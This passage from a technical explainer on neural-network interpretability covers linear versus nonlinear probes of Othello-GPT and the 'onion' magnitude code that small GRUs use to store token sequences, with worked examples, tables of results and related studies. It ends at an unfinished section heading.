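This looked like strong evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, since the network seemed to compute and use a feature that no linear probe could read. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, predicted that a different set of features would turn out to be linear, but Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on both that paper and the Othello one, expected the representation to be nonlinear. Nanda recounts the disagreement and the experiment that settled it in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*.

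Nanda had reached Olah's idea independently, by looking at individual neurons. One neuron in layer 5 responded when square D1 was white and E2 was black on odd-numbered moves, and when the colours were reversed on even-numbered moves. Black moves on odd turns and white on even ones, so the neuron tracked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move. A linear probe trained only on odd moves was almost perfect on those moves, and it worked fairly well on even moves with its output flipped.

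Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) measured this systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The table gives each probe's error at its best layer.

| Probe | Classes | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

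The linear probe beat the nonlinear one once it had the right labels, and its directions also worked for editing. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer, with no gradient descent. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method and 2.72 with no edit. Making an occupied square empty left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the nonlinear method. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports a linear board representation that affects the network's moves at certain layers.

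### Why "black" defeats a linear probe

A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. So "black" is the exclusive-or (XOR) of "yours" and "black to move", which is true when exactly one of the two is true. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Suppose the network stores $m$ and $t$ on separate directions. Any linear probe that reads them computes a score $am + bt + k$, where $a$, $b$ and $k$ are constants.

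| Disc | To move | Colour | Linear score | $\lvert m + t \rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mine | black | black | $a + b + k$ | 2 |
| yours | white | black | $-a - b + k$ | 2 |
| mine | white | white | $a - b + k$ | 0 |
| yours | black | white | $-a + b + k$ | 0 |

No choice of constants makes the probe work, because the two scores for black discs add up to $2k$, and so do the two for white discs. A working probe would need both black scores above its threshold and both white scores below it, which would make the black total larger.

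The black-and-white linear probe of Nanda and colleagues reached 75.0% accuracy, which fits this account. Discs cover about 53% of squares on average in these games, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on about 73.5% of squares (47% plus half of 53%).

A probe with a hidden layer can easily separate the colours. Two ReLU units compute $\lvert m + t \rvert$, as they computed the distance from zero in the one-axis example, and a threshold at 1 does the rest. Nanda speculated that the nonlinear probe had learned an exclusive-or of this kind. If so, the network had computed $m$ and $t$, and the probe combined them. A control task with random labels would not have detected this, because the probe was not memorising anything.

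This also explains how the original edits could succeed. On any given turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes its owner, so gradient descent through the nonlinear probe can work by pushing the activations along the linear "mine" direction. The edits showed that the network uses the board information, but they could not show that its format was nonlinear.

### How far relabelling goes

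The Othello case shows that a large gap between linear and nonlinear probes can come from probing for the wrong feature, even when interventions through the nonlinear probe work. It is also evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, because Olah made his prediction when the published evidence was against it.

Better labels may not close every such gap. In one sense relabelling always works, as it did for $x$ in the one-axis example. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but represents squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation, linearly. With too much freedom to relabel, finding a linear representation becomes trivial, and a 2025 theorem establishes a version of this for causal analysis.

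The labels "mine" and "yours" have a plain meaning, and each has its own direction. Changing a disc's owner along that direction changes the model's predicted moves as the rules of Othello require, so the labels are more than a convenient renaming. Relabelling helps much less with the base-4 stack, because the machine uses the bits separately as well as the whole number $q$.

Othello-GPT also had plenty of room for a linear code, unlike the small recurrent networks of the 1990s. Nanda estimated that the board takes up about 128 of the 512 dimensions in the model's activation vector, two for each square.

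## 2024: how a small recurrent network stores a sequence by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts, Manning and Geiger trained recurrent networks to memorise a short sequence and repeat it. These networks had much less capacity for their task than Othello-GPT had for its own. The largest networks gave each position in the sequence its own directions, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. The smallest used the same directions for every position and distinguished positions by magnitude.

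### The repeat task

Each input is a sequence of one to nine tokens drawn at random from a set of 30, with repeats allowed. A special token marks the end of the input, and the network then has to output the sequence in its original order. The hidden state must contain the whole sequence by the time the marker arrives, because the network can't look back at its input.

Csordás and colleagues trained networks on one million sequences and tested them on 5,000 others. There are about 20 trillion possible sequences of length nine, so a network can't succeed by memorising its training data. The hidden states ranged from 48 to 1,024 numbers, and networks of every size learned the task. Even the smallest repeated 95% of the test sequences without a mistake.

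While repeating a sequence, the network receives each of its outputs as its next input (autoregressive decoding). To repeat a, b, c, it outputs a, receives a, outputs b, receives b, and outputs c. The magnitude code depends on this feedback, even though the state already contains every token.

### How the gates set the scale

The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), a design that Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*. Csordás and colleagues chose it over the more common LSTM because a GRU has one state to edit and an LSTM has two. At each step, a GRU computes

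$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$

$$u_t = \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the current token's vector, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous state, and the $W$, $U$ and $b$ terms are learned. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

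The vector $u_t$ is the candidate, the new content that the network may write into its state. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much the old state affects the candidate. The update gate $z_t$ has one value for each entry, or channel, of the state. At $z = 1$ the candidate replaces the channel's old value, at $z = 0$ the old value stays, and in between the network mixes the two. (Cho and colleagues used the opposite convention, in which $z = 1$ keeps the old value.)

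Csordás and colleagues plotted the update gates as the networks read their input. In a network with 1,024 channels, each gate closes sharply, and different channels' gates close at different positions. If a channel's gate stays at 1 for three tokens and then drops to 0, the channel keeps a value computed from the third token until the input ends. Each position therefore has its own group of channels, whose gates close just after it, and a linear probe can read the token at any position from its group.

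A network with 64 channels has only about seven per position, compared with 114 in the large network. Its gates show a different pattern: they all close gradually and together. To see what this does, suppose that every channel's gate is 1 at the first token, 0.29 at the second and 0.10 at the third, and that the candidate is simply the current token's vector. For the input a, b, c, the state is then

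| After | State |
|---|---|
| a | $a$ |
| b | $0.71a + 0.29b$ |
| c | $0.64a + 0.26b + 0.10c$ |

The final scales of the three tokens, relative to the first, are about 1, 0.4 and 0.16. Each token enters at a smaller scale than the one before, and later updates shrink everything already in the state by the same proportion.

The first token ends up largest only if the gates fall over the sequence. With all gates fixed at 0.6, the same input would leave $0.6c + 0.24b + 0.096a$. Neighbouring tokens would still differ by a factor of 0.4, but the latest token would be the largest, as in the stack codes of the 1990s.

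### Storing and peeling three tokens

Csordás and colleagues also built a toy model that uses this code by design. It has a memory vector $h$ and a separate number $s$ for the current scale, and its update is

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + s_t x_t$$

During the input, $s$ takes the values 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. When the model starts to receive its own outputs, $s$ takes the values −1, −0.4, −0.16 and so on, so the update that added each token now subtracts it. The output layer is a set of weighted sums followed by a softmax. Training adjusts only the token vectors and the output layer. All five runs reached perfect accuracy on the validation data.

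The arithmetic is easiest to follow with four orthonormal tokens, meaning that their vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Let a be (1, 0, 0, 0), b be (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on for c and d. After reading a, b, c, the memory is

$$h = a + 0.4b + 0.16c = (1,\ 0.4,\ 0.16,\ 0)$$

The output layer can use each token's coefficient as its score and pick the highest:

| Step | Memory | Output | Subtracted when the output is fed back |
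|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.4, 0.16, 0) | a | $a$ |
| 2 | (0, 0.4, 0.16, 0) | b | $0.4b$ |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0.16, 0) | c | $0.16c$ |

The name "onion representation" comes from this process, in which removing the outermost layer exposes the next. Without the feedback, the toy model would have nothing to subtract, and *a* would remain the outermost layer.

A real GRU's update equation can perform the same operation without a separate scale variable or subtraction step. Suppose the state is $0.64a + 0.26b + 0.10c$ and the network has just output a. With a gate of 0.5 and a candidate of $-0.64a$, the new state is $0.13b + 0.05c$. The update removes a and halves the other coefficients. Halving them doesn't change the next output, which depends only on which coefficient is larger.

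Replacing a token in the memory takes one addition. To change position 2 from b to d, we add $0.4(d - b)$, which turns (1, 0.4, 0.16, 0) into (1, 0, 0.16, 0.4). The model then outputs a, d, c. The same addition works for any sequence with b in position 2, but it can fail when another token is there, because it always subtracts b. If the memory holds a, c, b, the addition gives (1, −0.24, 0.4, 0.4), and c and d tie for second place.

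Repeated tokens share a direction, so their layers add up. The sequence a, b, b becomes $a + 0.4b + 0.16b = a + 0.56b$. After outputting and subtracting a, the model outputs b and subtracts $0.4b$. That leaves $0.16b$, so it outputs b again. Only positions 2 and 3 together give b a coefficient of 0.56, so the coefficient identifies both positions.

Matching pursuit, a method from signal processing, works similarly. It finds the dictionary direction that best matches a vector, subtracts the vector's entire component along that direction, and repeats the search on the remainder. It would therefore remove $0.56b$ in one step, where the toy model takes two. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds matching pursuit into a sparse autoencoder.

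Models of human memory for lists also use decreasing strengths. In the primacy model, which *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* uses for its simulations, the first item has the highest activation, each later item has one unit less than the item before it, and recall picks the most active item. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* describes a related model in which reading out an item suppresses it, so the next strongest can follow.

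### Why the factor must stay below one half

If no token ever occurred twice and all tokens were perpendicular, any factor below 1 would work, because the coefficients would decrease in the right order. Repeated tokens set a stricter limit. The hardest case is one token followed by many copies of another, since all the later layers then add up along a single direction. With a factor of $\gamma$, their total relative to the current layer is at most

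$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1 - \gamma}$$

At 0.4, this comes to 0.67, so the current layer is always larger than the later layers combined, by at least a third of its own size. At 0.5 the limit is exactly 1, and a long enough run of copies brings the later layers' total arbitrarily close to the current layer's size. Above 0.5 the total can exceed it. With a factor of 0.6, for example, the sequence a, b, b, b becomes $a + 1.176b$, and the model would output b first.

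A smaller factor gives a wider margin but makes the last layers tiny. The ninth token's scale is 0.00066 with a factor of 0.4 and 0.00000001 with a factor of 0.1.

### Why a linear probe can read only the first position

Because every position uses the same directions, Csordás and colleagues argue that any direction cuts across several layers of the onion. In a sequence of three tokens, b's coefficient has eight possible values, one for each set of positions that b might occupy:

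| b's coefficient | b in position 1? | b in position 2? | b in position 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no |
| 0.16 | no | no | yes |
| 0.4 | no | yes | no |
| 0.56 | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 1.16 | yes | no | yes |
| 1.4 | yes | yes | no |
| 1.56 | yes | yes | yes |

A threshold of 0.8 on b's coefficient perfectly detects whether b comes first, even in longer sequences, because the coefficient stays below 0.67 otherwise. No threshold works for the second position, since 0.4 means b is there but lies between 0.16 and 1, which both mean it isn't. For the third position, the answer alternates between yes and no all the way down the table. Each coefficient packs several digits into one number, much like the base-4 stack.

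A linear probe can also use the coefficients of the other tokens, but they don't solve the problem. Consider three sequences and their states:

| Sequence | State | Token in position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, a | $1.16a + 0.4b$ | b |
| b, a, a | $0.56a + b$ | a |
| a, a, a | $1.56a$ | a |

The state for (a, b, a) is 0.4 times the state for (b, a, a) plus 0.6 times the state for (a, a, a). Any weighted sum of the activations therefore gives (a, b, a) a score between the scores of the other two sequences. A probe for "position 2 holds b" should score those two below its threshold, but then it also scores (a, b, a) below the threshold. A softmax probe with one score per token fails for the same reason, because the difference between its scores for b and a is itself a weighted sum plus a constant.

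*Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) uses the same step to prove that some recurrent models whose state is a single number can't solve a small recall task. In those models, the final state for one sequence lies between the final states for two sequences that need a different answer.

The argument also holds without repeated tokens. Among the six orderings of a, b and c, the two with b in the middle have an average state of $0.58a + 0.4b + 0.58c$. The other four have the same weighted average if each ordering that starts with b has weight 1/7 and each that ends with b has weight 5/14. A linear probe must therefore get at least one of the six wrong.

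Once the model has subtracted the first token, the second becomes the top layer, and a threshold at 0.32 reads it perfectly. So each reading is linear, and the nonlinear part is picking the winner and subtracting it before the next reading.

### Directions that rotate with position

In the toy model, a token has the same direction at every position. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, using an LSTM that repeats English words one phoneme (speech sound) at a time. They measured how much each phoneme changed the network's state. The change was largest for the first phoneme and shrank with position, as in the onion code. The change stayed flat across positions in three untrained networks of the same design, so the decrease came from training.

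However, the same phoneme produced similar directions at neighbouring positions but nearly perpendicular ones at distant positions. Momeni and colleagues propose a "spiral" code, in which each phoneme's direction rotates steadily as its scale shrinks.

They compared the two codes by editing the state, much as in the change from b to d above, and checking whether the network produced the intended sequence. When the edit turned a real word into a made-up one, edits based on the spiral succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 63% for edits based on the onion code. Most of the difference came from the fourth position onwards, where shrinking scales alone leave the positions hard to tell apart. Edits that assumed a separate subspace for each position never succeeded on this test, so the rotation had not turned the code into the linear one that large GRUs use.

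These results come from a single trained network, and English words follow patterns that random tokens do not. The results suggest that the toy model captures the shrinking scales well, but that a trained network can combine them with changes of direction.

Momeni and colleagues also found that, as a word went on, responses in human auditory cortex changed less from one phoneme to the next. That matches the shrinking scales, though it doesn't show that the brain uses them to tell positions apart. Existing recordings contain too few repeated phonemes to test for rotation.

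### Access and precision

The onion code gives access to the tokens only in order. To reach the fifth token, a decoder has to identify and subtract the four before it. Csordás and colleagues note that this suits recalling a sequence forwards or backwards but can't serve as general storage, where a network might need any position at any time. A large GRU avoids this problem by giving each position its own channels.

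Because the model peels in order, one mistake can also spoil every later output. Suppose the toy model holds a, b, c but receives b as its first output instead of a. Subtracting b leaves (1, −0.6, 0.16, 0). The model then outputs a and subtracts only $0.4a$, which leaves a on top, so it outputs a again. The resulting sequence is b, a, a, which is wrong at every position.

Numerical precision limits how many layers can share one entry of the state, because the smallest must be large enough to survive rounding. With a factor of 0.4, each layer uses about 1.3 significant binary digits, so the 24 digits of a 32-bit number are enough for about 18 layers. The 16-bit format bf16, which is common in machine learning, has only eight significant digits, enough for about six layers. The seventh layer has a scale of 0.0041, which is smaller than the spacing of 0.0078 between neighbouring bf16 values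 near 1.

This calculation suggests that nine tokens should not fit in bf16, yet Csordás and colleagues found that networks easily learned to use the onion code in that format. They suggest that the network uses many channels as redundant copies, which is plausible because a token's direction can spread over many channels that round differently. If the rounding errors are independent, averaging over 64 channels reduces the error about eightfold. Csordás and colleagues do not establish how many tokens such a code can hold.

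## How the magnitude code was detected, and when networks learn it

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás and colleagues first guessed that a GRU keeps each position's token in its own subspace, a set of directions reserved for that position. They then guessed that it stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. They considered a magnitude code only after neither guess explained the smallest networks. They tested all three ideas on the hidden state at the end of the input, using five trained networks at each of six sizes from 48 to 1,024 channels.

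### Searching for one subspace per position

If each position has its own subspace, copying that subspace from one run into another should change only the token at that position. To test this, Csordás and colleagues drew a target sequence, such as b, d, a, c, and selected each position with a probability of one half. If they selected positions 1 and 3, the source input would have the target's tokens at those positions and random tokens elsewhere, for example b, e, a, f. The base input would have the target's tokens at positions 2 and 4 and random tokens at 1 and 3, for example g, d, h, c. Copying the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the source state into the base state should then make the network output b, d, a, c. They counted a swap as successful only if the whole output matched the target.

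Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger had developed earlier with other colleagues, learns from examples which directions to copy, since these aren't known in advance. For example, a state of two numbers might hold one value along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and another along (−0.8, 0.6). The values 2 and 1 then give the state (0.4, 2.2), and the values 5 and 3 give (0.6, 5.8). Copying the first entry of the second state into the first gives (0.6, 2.2), which changes the values from 2 and 1 to 2.12 and 0.84. DAS first rotates the states so that each value has its own entry. The states become (2, 1) and (5, 3), and copying the first entry gives (5, 1). Rotating back gives (2.2, 4.6), the state that holds 5 and 1.

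For a GRU, the operation is

$$\hat{h} = R^\top\big[a_k \odot R h_{\text{source}} + (1 - a_k) \odot R h_{\text{base}}\big]$$

where $R$ is the learned rotation and $a_k$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which rotated entries belong to position $k$. Csordás and colleagues learned these lists as well, because a network might give early positions more room. (Every sequence has a first token, but only about one in nine has a ninth.) Each entry belongs to one position or to none, which leaves space for other information, such as the sequence's length. A technique called Gumbel-softmax makes these yes-or-no choices trainable by gradient descent. The GRU's own weights stay fixed throughout, and the search adjusts only the rotation and the lists, so that the output after a swap comes closer to the target.

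The table gives the share of successful interventions for this hypothesis and the two that followed.

| Channels | Swap one subspace per position | Swap subspaces for token pairs | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Position swaps succeeded almost every time in the two largest network sizes and never in the two smallest. The paper's introduction says the 128-channel networks also have position subspaces, but swaps in those networks succeeded only 1% of the time.

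### Pairs of neighbouring tokens

Under the second hypothesis, a network that has read b, d, a, c stores the pairs (b, d), (d, a) and (a, c). If the network receives its own outputs, then after outputting d it could find the pair that begins with d and output the second token, a. This can't be the whole method, because a repeated token may begin two different pairs, and about three quarters of random nine-token sequences contain a repeated token.

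Changing one token means replacing both pairs that contain it. Csordás and colleagues therefore changed a single token at a time, and chose source and base inputs with the same neighbouring tokens. The pair swaps worked 97% of the time at size 256 and 54% at size 128. Pair swaps must work wherever position swaps do, so the perfect scores at the two largest sizes are not evidence that the networks store pairs.

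Even at size 256, the network probably does not treat each pair as a unit. If every pair had an unrelated direction, the vector needed to turn b into d would depend on the neighbouring tokens. The onion edit adds the same vector regardless of the neighbours, and it succeeded 91% of the time at this size. The pair subspaces may just hold the separate contributions of two tokens.

### Editing a token by its scale

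Neither kind of swap worked at sizes 48 and 64, although these networks had learned the task. Their gates, which close gradually and all together, led Csordás and colleagues to the third hypothesis. To test it, they replaced the token at position $j$ by adding a scaled difference of two token vectors:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

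The 30 token vectors $E$ are learned for this purpose and are separate from the network's own input vectors. The terms $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are also learned, with one value per channel. Setting $\gamma = 0.4$, $g = 2.5$ and $\beta = b = 0$ gives scales of 1, 0.4 and 0.16, which reproduces the edit in the toy model.

The edit succeeded 87% of the time at size 64 and 83% at size 48. As a control, Csordás and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, so that the scale could change only by one unit per position, and accuracy fell to 21%.

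A position swap changes about half the tokens at once and the onion edit changes only one, but this difference can't account for the gap in their results. If single changes worked 87% of the time and failed independently, four at once would still work 57% of the time. Pair swaps, like the onion edit, change only one token, and they reached 0.01. The onion edit also isn't much more flexible at this size. It has 2,176 learned numbers for a 64-channel network, and a rotation of 64 dimensions alone has 2,016 degrees of freedom.

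A more important difference is that a position swap copies numbers from a real source state, while the onion edit adds vectors that the researchers learned from outside. The onion edit also requires knowing which token to subtract. Csordás and colleagues prove that it is still equivalent to an interchange intervention if the state is described as a list of learned token vectors plus a remainder. In that description, the source run contributes only the identity of its token.

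### A nonlinear probe failed too

Csordás and colleagues also trained several probes to recover the sequence from the final state. On the 64-channel networks, a linear probe scored 0.01 and a multilayer probe 0.04. A GRU probe that did not receive its own outputs scored 0.25.

These figures must count whole sequences, since guessing single tokens at random would already give 0.03. A probe that reads the first token perfectly but misses the others would therefore score zero. Very short sequences could not raise its score much, because nearly all the test sequences have at least four tokens. The million training sequences include practically every possible sequence of up to three tokens, and the test sequences had to be different. The score of 0.01 is therefore compatible with the toy model, where a linear probe can read the first position.

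A probe designed for the onion code scored 0.97. It classifies the strongest token in the state, subtracts that token's vector at the scale for its position, and repeats:

$$y_t = \text{argmax}\, c(h_{t-1}), \qquad h_t = h_{t-1} - s_t \odot E_{y_t}$$

The classifier $c$ is a small network with one hidden layer and layer normalisation. Csordás and colleagues found that normalisation was not necessary but made training much faster. It probably helps because each subtraction leaves a smaller vector, and rescaling lets the same classifier decode every layer of the onion representation.

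They conclude that a decoder without feedback cannot read an onion representation. That is too strong as a general claim, because a large enough network could run all the rounds of picking and subtracting internally. But the multilayer probe did not learn to do this, even though a suitable decoder recovered nearly all of the information. A nonlinear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information.

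A linear probe can also succeed where position swaps usually fail. At size 256, the probe read 89% of sequences, but swaps succeeded only 18% of the time. A probe only has to tell the tokens apart, whereas a swap also requires each position's subspace to be separate from the rest.

### Feedback matters as well as size

Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion code to a shortage of dimensions. Giving each combination of 30 tokens and nine positions its own direction would take 270 directions, whereas an onion code needs only 30. The smaller networks have far fewer than 270 dimensions.

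Their control experiment shows that a lack of room alone does not make networks learn the magnitude code. They trained the same networks again, but during the output phase fed them a meaningless padding token instead of their own previous output. The table compares the two kinds of network at size 64.

| Measure at size 64 | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated correctly | 0.97 | 1.00 |
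| Position swaps | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Pair swaps | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Onion edits | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Multilayer probe | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Onion probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The network without feedback also has 64 channels, yet it solves the task perfectly and a linear probe decodes most of its sequences, so that size is enough for a largely linear code. The 270 directions don't have to be even nearly perpendicular. A softmax probe can distinguish thirty tokens arranged on a circle in two dimensions, so in principle nine positions could fit into 18 dimensions.

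At size 128, the effect of feedback is even clearer for position swaps, which succeeded every time without feedback and 1% of the time with it. Feedback makes the onion code practical because it gives the network the token to subtract at each step. At size 64, the networks without feedback were slightly more accurate, so feedback did not make the onion code the better solution there. The networks without feedback performed poorly only at size 48.

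In the control, DAS found pair subspaces in the 64-channel networks without feedback 95% of the time, so the failed swaps can't be explained by DAS not working on such small networks. The lower score for position swaps in these networks suggests that neighbouring positions overlap. Pair swaps tolerate some overlap because the source and base inputs have the same neighbouring tokens.

### Why onion edits also work on linear codes

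In the first table, the onion edit succeeds at every size, including 1,024, where each position has its own subspace. It also works on large networks trained without feedback, with success rates of 0.76 at size 128, 0.92 at 256 and 0.98 at 1,024. Position swaps work perfectly on all of these networks, so a linear account already explains them.

Csordás and colleagues attribute this to the freedom each channel has in the edit. In a large network, an edit at position 5 should change the channels for position 5 and leave the others unchanged. No single exponential curve is 1 at position 5 and 0 at the other eight positions, but a weighted sum of nine exponentials with different rates can take any nine values. A network with hundreds of channels has many rates to combine, so the edit can imitate separate subspaces, and does so better as the network grows.

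By itself, a successful onion edit is therefore poor evidence of an onion code, especially in a large network. (The 2025 theorem on causal analysis concerns a more extreme version of this risk, in which the maps have unlimited flexibility.) The onion probe has the same problem: at size 64, it works almost as well on networks trained without feedback as on those trained with it.

The evidence for the onion code at size 64 is the whole pattern of results. Edits by scale work, while both kinds of swap and both ordinary probes fail. On networks of the same size without feedback, scale edits succeed half as often, and pair swaps and ordinary probes work. At size 128 the pattern is less clear, with pair swaps at 0.54, the linear probe at 0.31 and the multilayer probe at 0.55, so those networks may use a mixture of codes.

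### Tests in other recurrent networks

Csordás and colleagues suspected that LSTMs would learn the same code and thought that transformers and state-space models might, but they tested only GRUs. The phoneme experiments by Momeni and colleagues come closest to replicating the result in an LSTM. Other studies since have measured related properties but have not tested directly for magnitude.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained networks with 256 channels to copy or reverse six-token sequences, and fitted a separate linear probe for each position. The table gives each probe's accuracy in percent.

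| Position | GRU, copying | GRU, reversing | LSTM, copying | LSTM, reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 58.7 | 100.0 | 65.9 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 85.8 | 97.8 | 70.6 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 91.5 | 91.1 | 75.4 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 86.7 | 87.1 |
| 5 | 94.3 | 100.0 | 85.1 | 98.9 |
| 6 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 96.2 | 100.0 |

The probes are most accurate on the token that the network must output first, which is position 1 for copying and position 6 for reversing. An onion code would produce this pattern, because the token output first is stored in the outermost layer. In simple recurrent networks of the same size, which have no gates, linear probes read every position with at least 99.8% accuracy. Gates may therefore contribute to the pattern.

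Weak probes could produce it too. A token stored at a small scale on its own direction is linearly readable, but a probe has to learn large weights to read it, and these probes trained for only five epochs. For position 1 in the reversing LSTM, Zhang and McCoy also calculated a linear probe from a mathematical model of the state. It scored 75.6%, about ten points more than the trained one, so the trained probe may have fallen short of what a linear readout can do. (The calculated probe may also have had an advantage, because the model behind it covers both of the LSTM's states.)

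That model treats the state as a sum of vectors, one for each combination of token and position. When Zhang and McCoy replaced the real state with the model's version, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time on average. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues ran the same kind of test on networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. One was a transformer that had to compress the whole list into a single vector, as a recurrent network does. When the model counted positions from both ends of the list, its substitutes worked at least 97.3% of the time on average for every combination of architecture and task.

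These results do not distinguish an onion code from position subspaces, because both are sums of one vector per token and position. In the onion state $a + 0.4b + 0.16c$, however, the vectors for the same token at different positions are parallel. McCoy and colleagues note that linear readout is exact when the vectors for the positions are linearly independent, which parallel vectors are not. Comparing a token's fitted vectors across positions would show which code a network uses.

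Shrinking scales alone also do not show that a network uses a magnitude code. Sharma (2025), in *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs*, studied small networks that reproduce a stream of inputs after a fixed delay. For a linear network with a two-dimensional state, the best arrangement is an inward spiral in which each past input rotates and shrinks at every step, but the readout is still a plain weighted sum. Sharma proves that linear networks must forget old inputs in this way for their error to stay finite on ever longer sequences.

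### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent networks whose state changes by a linear rule with weights that depend on the input. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compared Mamba and Mamba-2 with a transformer, an LSTM and a GRU, all with four layers and 128 channels. The models tracked whether the number of ones so far was odd (parity), the combined effect of successive permutations of three objects, or the current depth of nested brackets.

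The layer at which a linear probe could read the answer depended on both the task and the architecture. For parity and permutations, the answer became clearly readable only in the last layer of Mamba and the older recurrent networks, but built up gradually in the transformer. For brackets, the probe could read the answer in the transformer's first layer, while in the other networks it built up over several layers. Jiang also tried a probe with a hidden layer on Mamba and the transformer. At the layers where the answer became readable, this probe improved on the linear one by at most 0.75 percentage points. In Mamba's first layer on the bracket task, the gain was about six points, which Jiang takes as a sign of a partly nonlinear code that later layers make linear.

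These experiments provide little evidence about whether Mamba can learn an onion code, because they lacked both conditions that favoured the code in GRUs. The models had plenty of room, with 128 channels for answers that had at most 11 possible values, and they never had to reproduce a sequence from their own outputs.

In one of Jiang's deletion experiments, the network may have used a nonlinear code. Deleting a single probe direction removed almost no information, since a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. Jiang therefore kept fitting probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe beat chance or the procedure reached its limit. In one of the four Mamba networks trained on parity, this meant deleting 23 directions from the last layer. A new linear probe then scored 51.4%, close to chance, but the network's accuracy did not fall.

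Only the final normalisation and the output head come after that layer. The head may have used a linear trace of parity that the probe missed. It may instead have used information in the vector's length, which normalisation can turn into a difference in direction, as in the one-axis example with a constant second entry. Fitting linear probes before and after normalisation, with those 23 directions deleted, would help distinguish these explanations.

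## What the magnitude code does to the linear representation hypothesis

Smith distinguishes a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that all features are directions, from a weak form, which says that some are. Csordás and colleagues present the onion code as a counterexample to the strong form. But the code may not contradict even that form, because every token in it has a direction, and in the toy model b has the same direction at every position. To test the hypothesis, we need to know what a feature's direction is supposed to do.

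### Addition, scaling and readability

Chris Olah gave a definition in July 2024, in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah wrote that *Toy Models of Superposition* had run together two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The second matters more on this view, because most interpretability methods could adapt to features with several dimensions. A representation is mathematically linear if it meets two conditions:

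- Composition as addition: the network represents several features at once by adding their vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: making a feature's vector longer or shorter makes the feature more or less intense, but does not change what it means.

If a vector means "this text is about dogs", then half of that vector should mean that the text is slightly about dogs, not that it is about cats. Each feature thus has a ray from the origin with one meaning along its whole length.

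Olah also considered a third condition, that features be "almost linearly readable", meaning that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise. Olah was not sure how to formalise this or whether it belonged in the definition.

The onion code meets the addition condition because the toy model's memory is a sum with one term for each token. After the tokens a, b, c, the memory is $a + 0.4b + 0.16c$.

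The magnitude code fails the scaling condition because the size of b's coefficient encodes where b occurs. The table shows what the toy model outputs if we change only b's coefficient in that memory.

| b's coefficient | Output |
|---|---|
| between 0 and 0.16 | a, c, b |
| between 0.16 and 0.56 | a, b, c |
| between 0.56 and 1 | a, b, b |
| between 1 and 1.6 | b, a, a |

Scaling b within a row changes only the scores behind the output, which is roughly what a change of intensity should do. Scaling b far enough to reach another row changes the output sequence. Shrinking it moves it to a later position, and enlarging it makes it repeat or come first. In the last two rows, c disappears.

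*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a similar conflict for features whose size encodes a value. If a feature encodes a cosine, scaling it gives a different cosine or a number outside the range −1 to 1, not a stronger version of the same cosine. The paper suggests that such features may be exceptions to mathematical linearity.

### How badly a linear readout does

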